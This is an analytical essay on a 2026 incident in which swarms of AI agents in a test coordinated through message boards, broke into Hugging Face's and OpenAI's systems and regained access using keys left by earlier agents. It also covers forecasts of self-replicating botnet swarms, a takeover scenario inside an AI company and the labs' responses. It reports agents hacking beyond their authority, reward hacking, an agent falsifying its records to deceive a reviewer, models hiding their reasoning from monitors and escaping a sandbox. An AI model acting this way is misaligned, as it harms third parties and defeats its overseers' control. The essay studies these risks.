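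The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a group of research computers and used it to reach other internal credentials. In a separate test the same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the software service. The two groups had never worked together. What a group of agents learns can therefore outlast the group and pass to another model without any training, unless someone finds and removes it. This intrusion triggered the alert that exposed the whole incident, but it was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

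An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute involved more deception of people and less organisation than the Hugging Face attack. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) recounts how an agent in a security test tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Hugging Face agents made little effort to deceive people, so working in a swarm is not what makes an agent deceptive.

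Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. In *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that such escapes may become normal as models improve. He worries most about agents creating their own ways to communicate, because this could help them develop misaligned goals together.

### A devoted collective or persistent cheating

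On one reading of the Hugging Face attack, the agents formed a collective with aims of its own. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and information that might be useful to the "swarm", as some of them called it. If agents readily take on a group's goals, better-designed tests would not remove the danger, because the group could adopt a different goal.

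The other reading is that this was reward hacking by unusually persistent agents whose normal safeguards were off. All the large projects were meant to help agents pass the test. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, although these make up only 22% of the test. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI found that in its own rewarded training tasks, agents had increasingly learned to search their surroundings for shortcuts when the intended route was blocked.

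The evidence favours reward hacking as the source of the goal. But reward hacking doesn't explain all of the cooperation, since an agent pursuing only its own score had no reason to help others once it no longer expected to pass. The most likely explanation for the rest is that OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and this training carried over to agents it was never meant to meet. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, and lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident. The group pursued more than its members' individual scores, but nothing in the published record shows an aim unrelated to the test.

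OpenAI's evidence about safeguards supports the second reading. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold. But if 10% of 20,000 agents would otherwise have broken in, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 20 that did, and in July a single request for help was enough to start the main board. The test also measured how readily agents break into systems, which may differ from how readily they join a group that has already done so.

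Experiments could distinguish between these interpretations better than further study of the July transcripts. In the simplest one, researchers would tell a similar group of agents, partway through, that the scorer accepts the flags they already have. Agents interested only in their scores should submit the flags and stop, while a collective with wider aims would keep seeking access. Researchers could also ask agents with a good chance of passing to sacrifice that chance, since most of the known volunteers thought they had little to lose. Other experiments could compare models with and without training in teamwork, and give some agents an easy way to report a problem or declare a task impossible.

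Such experiments would need much stronger isolation than OpenAI had in July. They would also need the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated and locked away. The outside investigators never had a chance to question it. The records from 13 to 19 July, when agents moved on to OpenAI's own systems, might also show whether their aims had changed. OpenAI describes one such intrusion, which began on 9 July, as another attempt to complete a test task, but no outsider has reported on that evidence.

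### The objection to "rogue"

Moody objects to the common claim that these agents went "rogue", calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hides important issues. The word suggests that the agents turned against their makers, and the evidence for that is weak. They were trying to succeed at a test OpenAI had given them, with a persistence OpenAI had trained into them. "Rogue" also draws attention away from the people who set impossible tasks, turned off the safeguards and let testing continue after warnings.

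Yet it is hard to describe what happened without human terms. Even Moody struggles to see what other words would suit agents pressing each other to make sacrifices. "Rogue" is also accurate in a narrower sense, because the agents acted without authority and many of them wrote that they knew this. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an agent collective "acting offensively without authorization", which describes what the agents did without implying that they had rebelled. The harm to Hugging Face did not depend on the agents' motives.

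## What a more capable swarm could do

The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledges. In September 2026 he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", at a cost that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected the damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

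A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls. Criminals have run botnets since the early days of the internet, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). They usually hijack badly protected devices, such as security cameras and TV boxes, and use them to send spam, spread malicious software or flood a target with traffic. Amodei's forecast for March to September 2027 is about what a swarm could do, and he attaches no probability to it.

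For the forecast to come true, the swarm must be able to break into a very large number of machines, get computing power to run its models, and survive once defenders discover it. It also needs a reason to keep the machines after its original task is over. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided the first three requirements in a similar way for RepliBench, an early set of 86 tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep the copies running. The five models they tested, which are now well out of date, posed no credible threat, although they managed many of the separate steps.

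### Breaking in

Malicious software could spread very fast long before AI agents existed. MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, notes in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that in 1988 a student's program infected a tenth of the internet within a day. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Worms like these exploit particular flaws, so fixing those flaws stops them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine it reaches. It spread through a closed test network of Linux and Windows machines and smaller connected devices, and fixing one flaw would not have stopped it.

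The easiest part of Amodei's forecast to doubt is its claim about the "entire" internet. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out that the internet runs on equipment from many manufacturers with many operating systems, so there is "no central switch to flip". But an attack could be a catastrophe without reaching everything, so Amodei could be right about the damage even if he is wrong about the whole internet. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel says that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. An accident in 2024 supports his claim. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, one security firm's faulty update grounded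 flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview by having it attack a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. MalwareTech stresses the seven failures and estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. But the success rate was still rising when the attempts reached their limit of 100 million tokens, and Anthropic has built stronger models since.

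The small amount of damage in July is weak evidence of what the agents could do, because they had the access to do much more harm. They were looking for information about a scorer, and some of them refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

### Finding enough computing power

An ordinary botnet costs its owner very little because the hijacked devices only do simple work, but a swarm has to run large models. A company can monitor a swarm that uses its model and cut it off, and a swarm that uses a model anyone can download still needs chips to run it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

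In October Anthropic published experiments on whether agents could get around this by using household devices. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026), the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens per second, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about seven hours.

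Anthropic estimated that a fleet of such devices the size of Kimwolf, a real botnet of TV boxes, could still hold about 133,000 copies of a model, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study. Together, the devices would have at most the computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip. At 0.3 tokens per second per copy, the speed Anthropic's estimates assume, the fleet would produce about 40,000 tokens per second. It would need more than five weeks to generate 130 billion tokens, the number OpenAI's swarm used on the Navier–Stokes problem in about four days, and it would be running a far weaker model.

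Hijacked household devices could therefore keep a swarm going, but they couldn't make it very capable, whereas data centres could. Anthropic warned that future systems might target data-centre processors, though its experiments didn't show this. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, suggests that an AI system could run on a cloud provider's machines, either by paying for them or by hiding among a paying customer's work. The July agents did something slightly similar. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents gained the use of a cloud computer that a stranger had rented, although they used it to reach the internet, not to run models.

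Moving a large model is also hard to hide. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. This is a good objection to the idea that the strongest models could copy themselves across networks, but it applies less to small models on unmonitored home networks.

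### Surviving discovery

The July attack faded once a large batch of the agents' runs ended. A swarm that copied itself onto other people's machines would not depend on those runs continuing.

Models can already copy themselves onto other computers when the conditions are easy. Euronews (2026) describes a May study by Palisade Research in which models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke into computers with planted security flaws, copied themselves, and used the copies to attack further machines. Anthropic's October tests set a harder task for smaller models. Those with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but couldn't reliably complete the whole process. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed it, but only on simulated devices with an entry point that required no password. Anthropic projected that small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept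 improving at their past rate.

In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the study was interesting but had more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University was less dismissive, saying in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood of AI spreading by itself is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

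Such a network grows if each copy infects more than one new host on average before someone removes it, and dies out if the average is below one, as with the neutrons in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Anthropic estimated that a copy would need one to two days to infect another host. If defenders cleaned the average device within a day, the network would probably shrink. If nobody interfered and the number of copies doubled every one to two days, one copy could become a million in about three to six weeks. SQL Slammer could have doubled that many times in under three minutes.

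Slow growth gives defenders time, but the owner of an infected TV box may never notice anything wrong. MalwareTech points out that WannaCry still circulates years after its kill switch stopped it from locking people's files. Large botnets can still be taken down, as Emotet was in January 2021 after infecting 1.6 million systems. Some defenses require no breakthrough, though somebody has to pay for them. Anthropic suggests that internet providers could quarantine infected devices and watch for large transfers of model files, and that manufacturers could ship more secure devices.

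### An aim that outlasts the task

Amodei imagines a swarm about as misaligned as the one in July. He describes the agents' targets as unrelated to their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored. Agents with that aim have no obvious use for a botnet once the test is over. A more capable version of the same swarm might have fooled the scorer sooner and stopped.

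The forecast therefore seems to depend on the agents' aims changing as well as their abilities improving. A longer or open-ended task might be enough to change their aims. For example, an agent that a company has told to keep a service running could have a lasting reason to hold on to extra machines. A group's aims might also drift. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark argues that the July agents altered their goals collectively, and he worries that AI systems coordinate both better and much faster than people. The July record supports him on speed but is mixed on quality. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, and the agents never achieved their main goal.

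Sceptics also object that the agents in these incidents were running without their usual safeguards. The AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger told CBS News that the test was like taking the handcuffs off prisoners. In a similar case, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic says the models lacked the safeguards of its released products. It also says it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, and if Claude believed this, it wasn't knowingly attacking anyone.

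This is a strong objection to treating the incidents as a sign of how AI products behave. It is a weaker objection to the forecast, because developers will keep testing models without safeguards to find out what they can do, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence. If he is right, better containment would have prevented it. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

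### When people supply the aim

People can give a swarm a harmful aim through its instructions, as happened in the sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that attackers were using AI agents with software meant for testing an organisation's defences. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that they ran this software on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The weaknesses they exploited weren't new, but UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that agents can find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

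The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This is the best evidence on the defenders' side, because it comes from an agency that deals with real incidents. But attackers have no reason to use difficult methods while easy ones work, so those attacks don't show what a more capable swarm could do against well-defended targets.

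Many organisations also don't follow good practice. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual review began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. In *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, ITPro reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, sees a real prospect of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents and blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long.

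Defenders can use AI too, as Anthropic did when its cooperating agents found 266 flaws in open-source software. Developers who fix such flaws first leave fewer for attackers to find. MalwareTech is more doubtful about using AI to respond to attacks in progress. In 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from a first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. If an organisation needs 30 minutes to act on an alert, an instant alert from an AI system would still come too late. MalwareTech recommends making networks harder to move through beforehand, which hinders both human attackers and AI agents.

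Attacks that people direct and attacks that agents begin themselves need different remedies. Better alignment would do little against a criminal with an obedient open model, and Anthropic has seen attackers switch to such models after running into Claude's safeguards. Arresting criminals would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which agents began themselves. The public record doesn't show those agents copying their own weights, though. The models in the replication experiments did copy themselves, but researchers had set them up to do so.

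### Cotra's route through an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more worried about a swarm that starts by taking over the company that built it. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she had not expected the July incident to involve so many agents or message boards, agents making sacrifices for the group, or falsified records. She had also been wrong about the agents' motive.

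Cotra concluded that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her judgement of how far agents' behaviour had moved since the simpler reward hacks known half a year earlier, not a probability of takeover. She saw a jump in the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and duration of their goals, and their deceptiveness. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She expects the best agents to be capable of this within about six months of her writing, by early 2027.

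She gives no date for the rest of her scenario. The hidden group could recruit newer, more capable models and try to make them loyal to it. It could also weaken the systems that monitor it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could take control of its operations and the development of later models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too.

Her estimate of "more than 50%" assumes that the remaining distance is comparable to the distance already covered, which is hard to know. In July the agents tried to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Staying hidden from a company's staff for months could be much harder. METR has found that current models may be able to run small unauthorised operations inside AI companies. David Rein tested this inside Anthropic. But according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Rein found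 the models comically bad at parts of the job, such as hiding secrets from the AI systems that monitor them. Rein also found weaknesses in the company's defences that a model could exploit.

### Agents that are safe only on their own

Developers have mostly tested models one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this may not be enough and sorts the ways a group of models can fail into three kinds.

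Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. Each was correct by its own rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

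Conflict between agents with different goals leaves them with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. For example, Anthropic's three agents sabotaged each other while rewriting the same program. They had made self-replicating malware within four hours, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*.

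Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. After petrol stations in Germany began using automatic pricing software, profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. The programs had apparently learned to avoid undercutting each other. Collusion is also a problem for safety methods in which one AI system checks another, because the checker might cooperate with the system it is supposed to check.

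The July attack was mainly collusion in this sense, although the agents' disputes over shared files were miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues warn that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse, but they expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating. A more capable swarm would therefore probably be less hampered by the clumsiness that held the July swarm back.

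Tests of single agents can miss risks that arise when many agents run at once. Suppose an agent working alone starts an attack in one run out of 10,000. A developer that tests it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no attack. If the developer then runs 10,000 agents at once, there is a 63% chance that at least one starts an attack. How bad the attack gets depends on how many others join in, which the tests didn't measure. Over 90% of the July agents already on the message board joined in.

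### Copies that adapt without retraining

A swarm might also improve without any change to its models' weights. People have become far more capable over thousands of years through language, tools and writing, though their brains have changed little. Agents can similarly pass on notes, programs and instructions. If copies differ in what they pass on and some leave more successors than others, the more successful versions spread by natural selection, without anyone planning it.

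Small advantages compound quickly. Suppose 1% of copies carry notes that help them leave 2.4 successors each, while the rest leave 2. After 25 generations, about half of all copies would carry the better notes. At one to two days per generation, this would take roughly four to seven weeks.

There is some evidence for the first part of the argument. In Anthropic's replication study, a nine-billion-parameter model's success rate at setting itself up on a new device rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed notes to the next. The July agents also spread useful customs, such as mailboxes and signed messages, by imitation. But the replication study measured only one skill, and a small model can't use advice it doesn't understand, however good the notes are. If a network took days over each generation, defenders could also change their methods in the meantime.

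Selection could affect a swarm's aims more than its abilities. Agents that keep copying themselves leave successors, unlike those that finish their task and stop, so over time the population could come to behave as if it wanted to survive, even if no agent started with that goal. That would supply the lasting aim that the July swarm appears to have lacked. This is still theoretical. Guan and colleagues' worm was built to spread, so it doesn't show that such an aim can arise by selection.

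### How the two alarms combine

Swarms can contribute to self-improvement by providing labour for AI research, because many agents can write code and run experiments at once. Better research then produces more capable models, and so more capable swarms. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to, as METR estimates, the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's forecast would bring roughly as much progress as 11 to 23 months did before. His timeline depends on that acceleration continuing and on other companies accelerating similarly.

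The self-improvement argument also depends on some of the systems acting against people's wishes. A swarm with its own aims inside an AI company would meet that condition, particularly if it could reach the systems that train its successors. The July agents had administrator access to OpenAI's research computers, which was a step in that direction. Dwarkesh Patel argues that the public evidence doesn't rule out that the agents set up lasting hidden copies of themselves there, or even took their own weights. He doubts they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now.

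To control training, a swarm with access to research computers would still have to make a lasting change to the next model without anyone noticing. In the *RSI Control* experiments, even agents told to plant a hidden goal usually failed. But a swarm that stayed undetected could make many attempts, and each new model would give it another chance.

The objections to the botnet forecast apply differently inside an AI company. A swarm there doesn't need to assemble computing power from TV boxes or send huge files across the internet, because the models and chips are already in place. It also faces less of the diversity that protects the internet, because a company's systems are largely built to work together. Unlike the owners of a million infected devices, the company can switch everything off, but it first has to know that something is wrong. On 20 July, nine days after the agents got into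 Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

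## How the concerns are received inside the AI companies

Staff at frontier labs have worked with models that outsiders haven't seen, so their opinions are evidence on questions outsiders can't check. Many also own shares in their employer, or expect to, and those shares may rise if people come to see AI as more powerful. Their warnings are more convincing when they have little to gain by speaking, as in an anonymous research interview, or something to lose, as in a resignation.

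### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven were researchers at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify the other risks. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which is the fourth premise of the self-improvement argument. Six raised the risk that power would become concentrated, because the first company or country to automate its research might get too far ahead for anyone to catch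 up.

Nearly all the participants seem to have thought automated research could cause an intelligence explosion, though Field and colleagues don't give a count. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. Yet in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, for instance because computing power is limited. At least 11 participants must therefore have had such doubts and still ranked automated research among the most serious risks.

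Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and these figures describe only the 25 who agreed to talk. If the other 157 all disagreed with the majority, only 11% of those invited would rank the risk so highly, and if they all agreed, 97% would. Those who took part were probably more interested in the subject than most. Seven came from a search for papers on self-improvement and related topics, and ten through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. A training programme for AI safety researchers funded the work. Field and colleagues looked for people who disagreed, which reduces the problem without removing it.

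The exact counts also deserve some caution, because a single author sorted the answers into themes and Claude classified participants' positions for the charts. The paper's summary reports that 17 of 25 participants expect companies to keep more of their most capable systems for internal use, but the detailed results count only 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer, with four expecting public release and six giving mixed answers.

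Events have since partly supported the larger group on that question. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model for tasks such as coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it.

### Lab staff and academics

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because people often can't recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

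Each group could explain the other's views. A former lab researcher said that people inside the companies had seen one argument after another against rapid progress turn out to be false. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that a researcher who talks about an intelligence explosion can look like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that the labs depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Believers also tend to leave universities for the labs, so agreement within a lab partly reflects who chose to work there. Lab staff knew more about their own models, but money and self-selection would have pushed their opinions in the same direction, and 25 interviews can't separate these influences.

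Some people inside the labs also had doubts. One frontier researcher expected gradual change rather than a day when self-improvement suddenly begins. Another thought companies might automate AI research and find it was "not that big of a deal", in which case limits fixed in advance would have held back useful progress.

These opinions all predate most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. The researcher who expected gradual change also named milestones to watch for, including the point at which models no longer reason in text that people can read. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models have moved toward that point but haven't reached it.

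### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They saw a real risk that AI would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

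thezvi counted 1,224 signers the next day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 a few days later. They included Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that other senior executives signed as well.

Many people signed the letter, but its request was modest: it asks for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown now. thezvi, who supports the letter, points out that its careful wording let people sign without believing that the evidence already justified a slowdown, or endorsing a particular view of the danger. The signatures therefore show wide support for being able to slow down, but are much weaker evidence of how many employees want to do it. Signing was also a smaller personal risk than resigning, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

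In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, read the letter as implying that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down would be a good way to address them. The signers were more guarded on the first point, writing only that the leading companies believe they could be close. Fist and Khan recommend starting with policies that would do little harm if the risks prove overblown.

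Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Their involvement shows that people near the top of these companies take the possibility seriously, but not how likely any of them thinks an intelligence explosion is.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his accusation that the companies are racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers are more afraid in private than they sound in the press.

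Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote later that month that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. His support matters because he criticized his employer's pace under his own name and kept his job.

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. It is weaker evidence about what executives say in private, since readers have only his word for that, and it doesn't show that the danger is as great as he thinks.

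Calling Coxon a "whistleblower" could also mislead, because eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners on safety. He feared that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, could eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest grade of any company it assessed, but only a D+ for existential safety, the same as OpenAI.

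People who resign in public are likely to be more worried than the colleagues who stay. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls this timing an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think such events are more likely a few years away. Some of the most prominent people raising concerns also know each other well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. The magazine notes, for example, that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators.

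### Anonymous accounts of unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these people, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

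Some people inside the AI companies think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use, though those models could still help build their successors.

Anonymity protects employees who contradict their employer, but makes their motives and positions hard to judge. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. The most alarmed employees may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter.

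Some of the claims have support elsewhere. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that OpenAI's Astra model recognised that it was being tested about half the time, according to its testers. They also found that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The claim that stronger models invent cover stories is harder to check, because outsiders can't test those models.

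An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that an unreleased model can still be unsafe, and that the company might delay its work or withhold models despite the expense. In the statements Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that the models have been hard to control. Employees also said they feared that executives would put profits before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to that charge.

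### What company leaders have proposed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a leading advocate of rapid AI development until the attack on Hugging Face shook him. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

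In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. At about the same time, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies had swapped their usual roles.

Anthropic's public position changed within a month. In his September essay, published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models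 of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Support from rival executives is therefore far from an agreement, particularly since Amodei thinks some forms of coordination between companies would need government help to be legal.

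Pachocki went further in November with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit to staying below a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached an agreed milestone. He published OpenAI's own measurements to start the process, although he recognised that they would help competitors see where the company stood. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports his view that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

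His proposal still lacks a first limit and a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. Google DeepMind researchers replied that a good score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, a difficulty Pachocki had acknowledged himself. People who share his worry about the pace of development could also raise these doubts about his measure.

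At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones. Amodei rejected a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

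Some of Amodei's critics are more alarmed than he is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

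### Pauses and delays

Altman said the July attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The company stopped training its most advanced models again in late September. One of its agent systems had reached the web from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had used an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI had other agents look for weaknesses in its training environments, they found a limited route to the internet through almost every service the company had left connected.

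Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October, so this pause lasted less than two weeks. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI plans to keep them offline until it has better safeguards. This lasting restriction may matter more than the pause.

OpenAI's release of Astra is less consistent with its warnings. According to Rodriguez, the testers told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. She adds that in 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

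Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

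Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay stops one training run, but Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep improving the methods that the next run will use.

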